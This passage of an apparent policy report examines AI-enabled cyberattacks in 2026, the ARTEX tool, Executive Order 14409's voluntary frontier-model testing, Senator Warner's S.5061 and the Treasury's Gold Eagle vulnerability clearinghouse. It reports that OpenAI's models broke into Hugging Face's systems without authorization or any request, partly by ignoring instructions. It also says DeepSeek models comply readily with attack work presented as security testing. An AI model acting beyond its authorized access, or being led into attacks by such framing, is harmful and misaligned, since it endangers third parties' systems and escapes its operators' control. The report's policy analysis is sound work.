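There is no reliable total of attacks either. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX in dozens of real attacks in Japan, South Korea and the United States. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. A later count over almost six months found 8,427, nine in ten of which first appeared after Li withdrew the program (ThreatRoundup, 2026). These numbers are a poor measure of crime because researchers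 and legitimate testers also run ARTEX, but they do show that withdrawing the original did little to stop its spread.

On December 5 the FBI widened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward largely automated attacks and lists governments and law enforcement among the targets since October. ThreatRoundup notes that the announcement names no victims and gives no number of incidents. But earlier that week CISA said it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure organizations.

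The evidence that AI was involved is far stronger here than on Wall Street. Investigators have examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and saw which models the attackers were using. The program also sometimes leaves its name in a victim's network records. In a separate investigation, Amazon's security staff found several groups with links to China using ARTEX, one of which stole access to AI models and used it to search for more, Greig reports. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said that such tools had moved from experiments to sustained operations with minimal human intervention.

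In attacks described as "largely automated", people still choose the targets and supervise the work. AI models have also broken into other organizations' systems without authorization and with no attacker directing them, as OpenAI's did in July. These incidents show that models can attack real systems outside a test, but they are not evidence of what criminals or foreign governments are doing.

ARTEX does not need the best models to succeed. Chinese models are the most common in the installations that attackers control. The favorites are DeepSeek's Flash models, which are fairly cheap and appear to comply readily when a user presents the job as security testing. The FBI says that the tool is especially good at finding supplier portals, old services and internal applications that get less attention than a company's main products. Its activity is also conspicuous and may set off alarms, though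 defenders have little time to react. In some cases, security software on the victims' machines blocked the agents from spreading further. So far, attackers have mostly gained the ability to try many ordinary weaknesses quickly, rather than sophisticated exploits like those that made Mythos famous.

### Evidence that ordinary causes still dominate

Insurers have a good view of what attacks cost because they pay for them. *Humans, Not AI, Still A Cause of Most Cyber Losses* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Resilience, a cyber insurer, attributed 85.3% of its losses in the first half of 2026 to phishing, transfer fraud and other ways of deceiving people, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Jeremy Gittler, Resilience's head of claims, said that among its customers the company had seen "zero such attacks" by AI with no human involvement. The average claim that led to a loss fell from $784,000 in the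 first half of 2025 to $470,000 a year later, mainly because there were fewer very large ransom demands.

Resilience sorts losses by what went wrong at the victim, so the 85.3% can include losses in which AI played a part. If a criminal clones an executive's voice and an accountant sends the money, the loss counts as human error. Gittler said that AI was making these deceptions better by writing the emails or faking the call that an employee makes to check an invoice. The data show that deceiving people remains the most expensive problem for this insurer's customers, but not how much AI contributed to it.

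The share is also sensitive to a few large cases. Extortion with ransomware, malicious software that attackers use to demand payment, made up 73% of the losses but only 5.8% of the claims. Losses that began at a supplier fell from 33.5% to 2.3% of the total in one year, partly because fewer such incidents seriously disrupted customers' business. A drop that large raises the other categories' shares even if nothing else changes. These figures are compatible with Verizon's finding that exploits had become the most common way in, because Verizon counted breaches and Resilience measured financial losses.

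A more serious limitation is that Resilience's figures end in June, a month before the release of ARTEX. They are good evidence that AI agents were not causing large insured losses in the spring, but they don't cover the fall. Data for the second half of the year will be a much better test.

FBI officials also stressed the ordinary causes of attacks. At a conference in September, Jason Bilnoski of the bureau's cyber division said that criminals and states were using AI more and more, and that the trend had not yet peaked. But he said that the attacks of the next 18 months could be prevented by "the same things that would have prevented the attacks of yesterday". He was referring to ten basic measures, such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports that Bilnoski's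 colleague Colleen Ferranti told organizations to replace quarterly patching with continuous patching, starting with the greatest risks.

Bilnoski's claim fits most of what the FBI later wrote about ARTEX, which works best against neglected systems. It fits the Wall Street campaign less well. Larsen and colleagues describe how the same group got past multifactor authentication by deceiving employees, so that basic measure was not always enough. Continuous patching is "basic" in that everyone knows about it, but it isn't easy to do.

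The strategy that the FBI released the next day, September 9, gives AI a larger role in defense. The bureau plans to use it to sort large amounts of data, analyze malware faster and decide which victims to notify first. It also promises to put a specialist in industrial control systems in every field office. The strategy largely continues what the bureau was already doing.

### What can be attributed to AI

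The best-supported effect of AI on real attacks is greater speed and scale. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat conference in August found AI was accelerating attacks without replacing familiar methods. The ARTEX evidence supports this and also indicates that people with little skill can now run complicated operations. It is reasonable to call those intrusions AI attacks even though the weaknesses were old, because a small group working by hand could hardly have attacked so many targets at once.

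The share of the total damage that AI has caused is much harder to estimate. Nobody, including IBM and Resilience, has published figures that compare similar attacks with and without AI. AI may be involved in one in four breaches but make the decisive difference in far fewer, because clumsy phishing emails sometimes work too.

Other trends reflect the work of defenders more than attackers. The number of flaws found in popular technology products is on course to roughly double in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026). That figure counts discoveries, many of them by defenders, rather than attacks. Greig and Smalley report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked November outages at several banks, airlines and technology companies to the rush to repair vulnerabilities that AI had found. Systems taken down for patching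 had not come back as expected. If he is right, AI contributed to the outages through defenders' work rather than through attacks.

The government's measures to find and repair software flaws faster should help against tools such as ARTEX, at least where the victim's weakness is an unpatched program, but they would not have stopped the calls to Wall Street. Testing American frontier models before release may delay the arrival of abilities like those in the Zero Energy test, but it has no direct effect on attackers who already get results with cheap Chinese models.

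## Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary testing of frontier models

The government's program for testing American frontier models is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order directs only federal agencies and imposes no new legal duties on companies. However, the government has other ways to make companies cooperate and has used some of them.

### What the order requires

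*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) takes up three pages in the Federal Register. In the opening section, Trump credits the country's lead in AI partly to his refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but concedes that advanced models bring "new national security considerations". The rest is mostly a list of tasks for agencies, with deadlines of 30 or 60 days, which fell on July 2 and August 1.

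| Provision | Responsible | Deadline | Effect outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | None |
| Defense of military networks | Secretary of War | July 2 | None |
| Defense of civilian federal networks; security tools for states and operators | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 | Offers of help; only federal agencies must obey CISA's directives |
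| Clearinghouse for vulnerabilities | Treasury | July 2 | Voluntary |
| Search for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | None, except for those who apply |
| Hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | None |
| Classified benchmark for frontier models | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director sets the threshold | August 1 | None directly |
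| Framework for early government access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Voluntary |
| Prosecution of AI-assisted crime | Attorney general | None | Existing criminal law; no new offenses |

Some of these tasks are worded too loosely for anyone to tell whether an agency has completed them. For example, the Pentagon and the committee that oversees national security systems had a month to "prioritize" the defense of their networks, but the order sets no standard for having done so. CISA's tasks are more concrete. It has to issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow, and make security tools easier to get for states, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools can include covered frontier models, the order's term for models whose hacking ability passes a threshold set by the government.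 A utility could use that same ability to find weak points in its own systems.

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury a month to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, confirms them and prioritizes repairs. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators. The clearinghouse began work on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline.

The section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, since a president cannot create crimes by order. It may change which cases prosecutors take up first, but it can do little about attackers abroad, such as the Chinese state-backed hackers whom Microsoft blamed for the ConnectWise intrusion. It also fits July's accident poorly, because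 the main computer crime law punishes intentional access and nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face.

The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that nobody had settled what resources the testing would need. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's AI order, which Trump rescinded. But according to the report, the focus has shifted from safety, such as giving models human values, to security, meaning protection against attacks.

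### The May drafts and the cut from 90 days to 30

Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Axios reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them, and the signed order essentially follows that idea. This is much less strict than drug approval, which Kevin Hassett used as a comparison in early May.

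Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were already competing for the testing work. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described plans for voluntary testing that seemed to favor the intelligence agencies. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for those agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. He also wanted Commerce to have a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

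The White House called off the signing of the May draft, and Trump signed the final order weeks later. The biggest difference between the two was in the testing scheme, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Press accounts of the draft gave the government 90 days for its review, and the published order gives it 30. Testing was already voluntary in the plans that Nextgov/FCW described in May, so the companies that objected got a shorter review rather than a change from compulsory to voluntary testing.

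Several news reports misstate which release the 30-day period precedes. California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*, for example, says companies would submit models 30 days before full public release. Under the order, the government gets access for "up to 30 days" before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which are organizations that receive it early so that they can strengthen their defenses. Public release comes later, and the order sets no date for it. A review tied to public release would have missed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April without planning a general release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer who offered the government a week would still be within the order's terms.

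Even after the cut, thirty days is probably enough to measure how well a finished model can hack. Britain's AI Security Institute needed only hours for each run of its hardest test, although preparing such tests and interpreting the results takes much longer. Thirty days is far too short for defenders to repair the flaws the model finds, as the backlog in open-source software shows. But most of that work would fall in the later period, when trusted partners have the model, and the order does not limit how long that period lasts. The Congressional Research Service still lists too short a review as one of the scheme's possible gaps.

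### How the testing works

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA first develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting ONCD, CISA and others, the director of the NSA decides what level of ability makes a model a covered frontier model. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark may resemble public tests in which models exploit old browser flaws or attack a simulated company.

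A developer who thinks a model in training might qualify can then ask the government whether it does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials at the August 4 White House meeting encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. Testing a later version makes the results more accurate, because further training can add skills that an early version lacks. It also leaves less time to make changes if the results are bad, and by then the company will often have planned its launch.

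If the model qualifies, officials from several parts of the administration can examine it for up to 30 days. During that time, the framework limits which employees may use the model, requires that it be stored in a high-security environment and calls for detailed logs of everyone who gains access. These precautions matter because a stolen model could do more damage than a stolen report about it. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Companies might also face more probing questions than they would like about how they built and trained a model.

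In the last step, the developer and the government jointly select the trusted partners. The people who described the framework to Axios could not say who would qualify or whether foreign governments might. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Being selected could be commercially valuable, because a company with early access can fix its systems before its competitors do.

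#### What the tests leave out

The order provides only for a test of hacking ability. It does not cover whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon or whether it tends to ignore its instructions. The Hugging Face break-in was partly a failure to follow instructions. A hacking benchmark could have shown that OpenAI's models were able to break into another company, but not that they would do so without being asked.

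The framework also excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The order itself refers to "AI models" in general, so the administration could extend the testing to open-weight models, as it was considering in August, without a new order from the president.

For closed models, the framework refers to state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but people who heard the briefing said it does not clearly define either. "State of the art" is an awkward test for danger because the standard changes as models improve. A model among the best in the spring may be well behind by the fall and still hack as well as it did before. The order calls for a fixed level of ability, which would avoid this problem. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the program in any case.

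#### The NSA and the Commerce Department

The NSA has the strongest position in the order because its director sets the threshold. The Commerce Department only gives advice, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), even though CAISI has its own testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI's earlier agreements with NIST provided for access to major new models before and after release. So there are now two testing channels, one run largely by an intelligence agency.

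The NSA is much larger than CAISI and has some of the world's best hackers and code breakers, but it is also less open. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Office of Sen. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes that these reports came soon after the executive order. Publishing results need not help attackers. When the AI Security Institute described how GPT-6.2 Astra defeated its simulated network, it gave the number of successful runs and the main test conditions, which is enough for a bank or hospital to understand the danger.

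The NSA also has a use for the models it examines. In National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, signed three days after the order, Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. That experience makes it a good judge of hacking ability, but it may be less eager than a civilian agency for a developer to remove a skill that the NSA would like to use.

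#### What follows from a bad result

The order does not specify what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous. Officials can tell the developer and help decide who gets early access. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* notes that the program gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a release. Section 3(c) of the order states that the testing provisions do not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models.

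That clause stops officials from using this section of the order as the basis for a license, but it leaves their powers under other laws intact, so it is narrower than the ban on licensing that some accounts describe. Forlini reported one use of those other powers in June, when an export control took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company and the government had strengthened their security. A developer whose model did badly in a voluntary test could reasonably expect a similar restriction.

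### What has come out since August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials declared it complete on August 3, according to Axios. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the administration told AI companies it would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. The text was still not public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

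People who usually disagree about regulation disliked the secrecy. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

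Secrecy is also a practical problem for a voluntary program. People in the industry told Semafor that companies absent from the August meeting may decline to take part because they don't know enough about the terms. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* reasonably proposes publishing at least the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the model will need a review. This was fairly easy under Biden's order because the threshold was the amount of computation used in training, which developers know, although it is a crude guide to danger.

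#### The NSA's request for all models

Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would take advantage of it. He described many conversations with frontier model companies but did not name them or say whether any had given the agency a model before release, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

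"All the models" suggests a much bigger program than the one in the order, which covers only models above the threshold, but Kosiba may have been talking about more than testing. Access can also mean that the NSA uses a model through a company's ordinary service or runs a copy on its own machines. The New York Times had reported that the agency was already trying out Mythos on American military networks and assessing its ability to find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba's remark is good evidence that the NSA wanted a large role, but it does little to show that the voluntary testing had begun.

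Some pre-release testing took place before the framework was complete. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. These cases show that companies were willing to cooperate, but not that the new procedure works.

#### The report of a secret regime

The most important disclosure came on December 6, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret system of regulation.

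If this is accurate, testing is voluntary more in name than in practice, since a developer free to release a model would not need to worry about rejection. But VandeHei does not name the models, say how many there were or explain what legal power officials used. They may include Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose withdrawal was already public. "Rejected" could mean a formal order, or a phone call after which a company decided to wait. Still, the report is consistent with the government's actions in June and July, when it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit a release.

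VandeHei also reports that, starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

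This episode is probably the best argument for a cooperative system, because the companies reported the danger months before the public warning, and no hacking benchmark was likely to reveal it. It also shows the limits of cooperation, because outsiders cannot check whether a company that was asked to pause did so. VandeHei calls the government's actions "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right about the decisions, but telling Congress the rules behind them would not make them less sensible.

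### Senator Warner's mandatory alternative

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced Senate bill S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), on July 21. The bill would make the NSA's access compulsory. Warner was running for reelection and had made AI a defining issue of his campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

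Under the bill, a developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. This access would include the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and the software needed to run it. The order calls only for "access", which could mean a connection to the company's servers. The bill would therefore let the NSA study a model much more closely, but it would also create more copies that could be stolen.

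A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would develop the tests used to decide which models are covered. Its members would come from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, along with outside experts, some from AI companies and some with no ties to them. Members would have to disclose their financial interests and stay out of decisions that would benefit them or their employers. The board could meet in private to discuss classified matters, but it would have to give notice of its meetings and keep minutes. This is clearly better than letting one intelligence official set the threshold, though the board would probably be slower to react to a new model.

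The bill defines a frontier model as one that can perform, or could be modified to perform, tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety, so the definition covers more than hacking. It makes no exception for open-weight models, and the wording about modification readily applies to them because anyone can download and retrain them.

A developer who broke the access rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's security guidance. That is at least $36.5 million over a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. This would be of little help to developers of open-weight models, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

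Despite the penalties, the bill would not let the government stop a release. King &amp; Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The developer could ignore the NSA's guidance and release the model before the tests end, and the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements about the results. Some of the drafting also needs work, since the bill requires the NSA to rely where practicable on resources provided under Biden's AI order, which is no longer in force.

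#### Weighing the two approaches

The administration's case for voluntary testing rests on speed, cooperation and competition with China. The evidence is strongest for cooperation. The leading companies gave the government early access to models and told it about the cryptographic discoveries, though no law required them to do either. Companies that fear a fine may share only what the law requires. But the case for cooperation is weaker for companies that have not agreed to it. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June the White House was still publicly calling on Meta to submit its models for review. The next reluctant company might not respond to public pressure, and the Congressional Research Service names refusal by a major developer as a gap in the order.

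The argument about speed applies more to detailed rules than to a requirement that developers give access. Congress would not have to predict which skills will be dangerous next year, because the board could revise its tests. The 21-day period is also shorter than the 30 days that developers may already offer under the order.

Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China. He is probably right about closed models. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still months behind the American frontier in 2026, so a three-week wait would use up only a small part of the lead. All American developers would face the same wait, and much of it could overlap with their own final checks. The wait could hurt American open-weight developers more, because their lead over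 Chinese competitors is smaller or nonexistent. The bill would also apply to foreign models sold in the United States, but it is hard to see how the attorney general would collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory that gives its model away.

S.5061 would change less for companies that already cooperate than the word "mandatory" suggests. If VandeHei's account is right, the government already sometimes rejects models, which the bill would not allow the NSA to do. These companies would also gain a known deadline and a published procedure. The bill would matter most for a developer that refused to take part, and there the case for a legal duty is stronger than the case against. It is less certain that the NSA could test every qualifying model in three weeks and keep all the weights safe.

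King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session. On September 24, Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before release, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that a Republican objection had blocked it and that Warner had promised to keep trying.

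## Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

Testing a model before its release can warn defenders of coming threats, but it does not repair software. Executive Order 14409 leaves that task largely to Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse. When Gold Eagle launched on July 14, the White House (2026) said that it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, and promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" using only the government's existing powers and resources.

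### From a scan to an installed patch

A clearinghouse collects the same kind of information from many senders so that somebody can sort it once for all of them. Without one, ten companies might scan the same open-source library and each send its volunteer maintainers a report on the same flaw. Under the order and the officials' descriptions, the work should go roughly in this order:

1. A company, a researcher or a government agency has an AI model scan a program for vulnerabilities. Officials said that Anthropic's Mythos would be among the models used, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same code twice.
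2. The finder sends in a report that names the product and version and explains how an attack would work.
3. Software and human analysts check that the flaw is real. A model may, for example, have reported a mistake in code that no attacker can reach.
4. They compare the report with earlier ones and merge duplicates.
5. They rank what remains. CISA and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) already share a method for this, which sorts flaws into categories of urgency instead of giving each a numerical score.
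6. A coordinator privately notifies the software's maintainer, who gets time to prepare a patch before the public learns of the flaw. Specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure.
7. The maintainer writes and tests the patch, perhaps with outside help.
8. The maintainer publishes the patch, and operators install it. The clearinghouse is meant to tell operators which patches are urgent.

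Automation can speed up the sorting of vulnerabilities much more than their repair. Gold Eagle also has no power over the people who do the repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate companies, not to order them to fix their flaws.

### VINCE and the agencies involved

Much of the system Gold Eagle uses existed before it. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In 2020 it replaced its email-based process with a website, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Anyone can report a flaw there, even without an account. CERT/CC can then invite the finder and the affected companies to discuss the flaw there and agree on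 when to publish it. CISA uses VINCE for its own disclosure program.

Some reports on the July launch wrongly called VINCE a new platform and misspelled it "VINTS", which made Gold Eagle sound newer than it was. The limits of the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* show why the government wanted something more. A finder enters the details of one product by hand, can write a description of up to 20,000 characters and can attach one file of up to 10 megabytes. This is fine for a researcher who has found a flaw in a router, but an AI company with thousands of findings needs to send them in bulk.

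The Treasury houses and manages Gold Eagle, and CISA helps run it. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in CISA's program. The Pentagon's role is the least clear. Officials named it as a partner, and the order directs the Treasury to consult it through the director of the NSA, but its most concrete connection is that it sponsors SEI. SEI is a federally funded research and development center, which means it does research for the government under rules meant to keep it independent of commercial interests. At the launch, the administration did not say which agency would oversee daily operations.

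Public accounts also disagree about how the platforms connect. K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that receives AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes the reports as arriving in VINCE first and then going to Gold Eagle for triage. CISA's own description in August supports K&L Gates's account. The order matters to a company reporting a flaw because it determines who sees the report first.

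The arrangement was due to change again on September 17, when CISA planned to launch its own platform, VINCE-NT. CISA planned to require VINCE-NT for all reports to the agency after November 17, while CERT/CC would keep the older VINCE for its own work. If CISA has made the switch, its cases no longer run through the university's platform, but on November 30 CERT/CC's form still carried a notice that the launch was coming soon.

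### From the July announcement to the August fact sheet

On July 14, an official told reporters that a team of engineers from industry and government was working to "triage, prioritize, and fix" vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. One month later, CISA published a fact sheet that defined Gold Eagle much more narrowly, as "a software capability" for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication" of reports on flaws found with AI.

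| Part of the work | Officials on July 14 | CISA on August 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Frontier models find flaws; participants avoid duplicate scans | Not in the definition |
| Checking reports and removing duplicates | Included | The main purpose |
| Ranking | Engineers from government and industry rank the flaws | Gold Eagle helps CISA with the first triage |
| Repair | The same team helps to fix them | Not in the definition; qualifying reports open cases in VINCE |
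| Distribution | Officials are building a secure system | Not in the definition |
| Traditional reports | Not explained | Finders should keep using VINCE |

The law firm Faegre Drinker says in *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) that the fact sheet "substantially scaled back" the program and turned a broad coordination system into a layer that feeds VINCE.

There is good evidence that the layer was part of the design from the start. K&L Gates described the same pipeline from Gold Eagle to VINCE on July 29, more than two weeks before the fact sheet. At the launch, Cairncross called the platform built with SEI's help the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse. The next day, The Stack's *Gold Eagle* described the result as CISA "with some extra bits". CISA may also have been describing only the software it helps run, since the order still assigns the wider tasks to the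 Treasury. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, published in September, still lists faster patching among Gold Eagle's functions.

The fact sheet therefore looks like a clarification of how reports enter the system. It is less clear whether the administration has also given up on the rest of what it promised in July. The most valuable of those promises was a team of engineers to help fix flaws, which CISA's definition does not include. If that team is working in the Treasury or with a private partner, the administration has given the public little sign of it.

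CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements the work of companies and volunteers and does not replace it (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). That is a more realistic aim than the one in July, but it leaves out the help that small operators need most. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that sharing could "level the playing field" for local governments that cannot find and handle new vulnerabilities by themselves (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). They would benefit only if the clearinghouse sent useful information back out.

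### Why finding more flaws is not enough

A simple example shows where the bottleneck lies. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gold Eagle.

Suppose the clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports a week. If 40% are duplicates, 600 remain, and if half of those are valid, maintainers have 300 new vulnerabilities to fix each week. If they fix 100 a week, the backlog grows by 200 a week and passes 10,000 within a year.

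Doubling the scanning, with the same shares of duplicates and valid reports, would produce 600 real vulnerabilities a week, and the backlog would grow by 500 a week. Doubling the repairs instead would cut its growth to 100. Once maintainers cannot keep up, each additional report mostly lengthens the queue. More scanning does not make the software weaker, though, because the flaws already existed and an attacker might have found them first. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse* (Hsiao, 2026) reported right after the launch that analysts were already asking whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed, not whether it could find more.

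Even the modest version of Gold Eagle could give maintainers more time for repairs. Suppose a maintainer takes one hour to check a report and seven hours to fix a flaw. If the clearinghouse removes 400 duplicates and 300 invalid reports a week before they reach maintainers, it saves 700 hours, enough for another 100 fixes. The backlog would then grow half as fast. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, sees "real value" in this kind of filtering if the government does it well.

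But that benefit may be shrinking. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that worry about invalid reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organizations had become much better at weeding out a model's false findings. If 90% of the 600 separate reports in the example were valid, filtering would remove only 60, leaving maintainers with 540 flaws to fix and a backlog growing by 440 a week.

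Ranking becomes more useful as the backlog grows. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would exploit about four of each week's 300 valid flaws in the example. Maintainers who fix 100 a week could easily fix those four if somebody could identify them, but if they worked in random order, they would probably reach only one or two.

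Nobody can pick them out with certainty, and Bressers's count leaves out unnoticed attacks. But the government knows things that a volunteer maintainer doesn't, such as which industries criminals are attacking and what foreign intelligence services want to sabotage. It could use that knowledge to improve the ranking without revealing its sources, so it can probably contribute more to the ranking than to any other part of the process.

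Anthropic's record of about one known patch for every eight flaws reported suggests that the example is not too pessimistic.

### Whether the Treasury should be in charge

Most of the experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed thought the Treasury was the wrong choice. Moussouris said that vulnerability coordination depends on trust, which researchers, maintainers and vendors had built with CERT/CC and CISA over decades. She added that the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships." Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, pointed out that Congress had given this job to CISA before the administration hollowed out the agency. He would restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships instead.

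In the Treasury's favor, it knows the large banks well, and they were among the first companies to use Mythos. It also need not do the technical work itself as long as CISA and CERT/CC remain in charge of disclosure. This answers the objection about expertise fairly well, but it makes it harder to see what the Treasury's leadership adds.

A narrower objection is that legal rules may restrict SEI's work for the Treasury. K&L Gates notes that an institution such as SEI may work for agencies other than its sponsor only under limited authorities, and only when private companies cannot supply the service. The Treasury is not SEI's sponsor, and several companies now offer to coordinate vulnerability reports. The problem is probably manageable because CISA was already sponsoring VINCE before the order, but the rules could still limit what the Treasury can ask SEI to do.

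Trust is the more serious problem because participation is voluntary. Banks have a particular reason to hesitate, since the Treasury also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity lawyer who warns that a bank's reports to Gold Eagle could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. Companies depend largely on the 2015 information-sharing law for protection from such consequences. Independent researchers have weaker protection under a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Any administration can change that policy, and it does not stop private lawsuits.

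### Whether CERT/CC can handle the reports

Moussouris also doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts for a program of this size. She expects reports to wait for weeks or months unless funding increases. During that time, attackers with a similar model could find the same flaw.

SEI spokesman Paul Ruggiero told Cybersecurity Dive that software and AI would analyze and rank incoming reports before CERT/CC's staff received them. CISA also plans more tools around VINCE. This automation should help with duplicates and first checks. But the slow part of a coordinator's job is often finding the right person at a company and persuading several vendors to publish on the same day. AI can draft messages to vendors but can't ensure that they reply.

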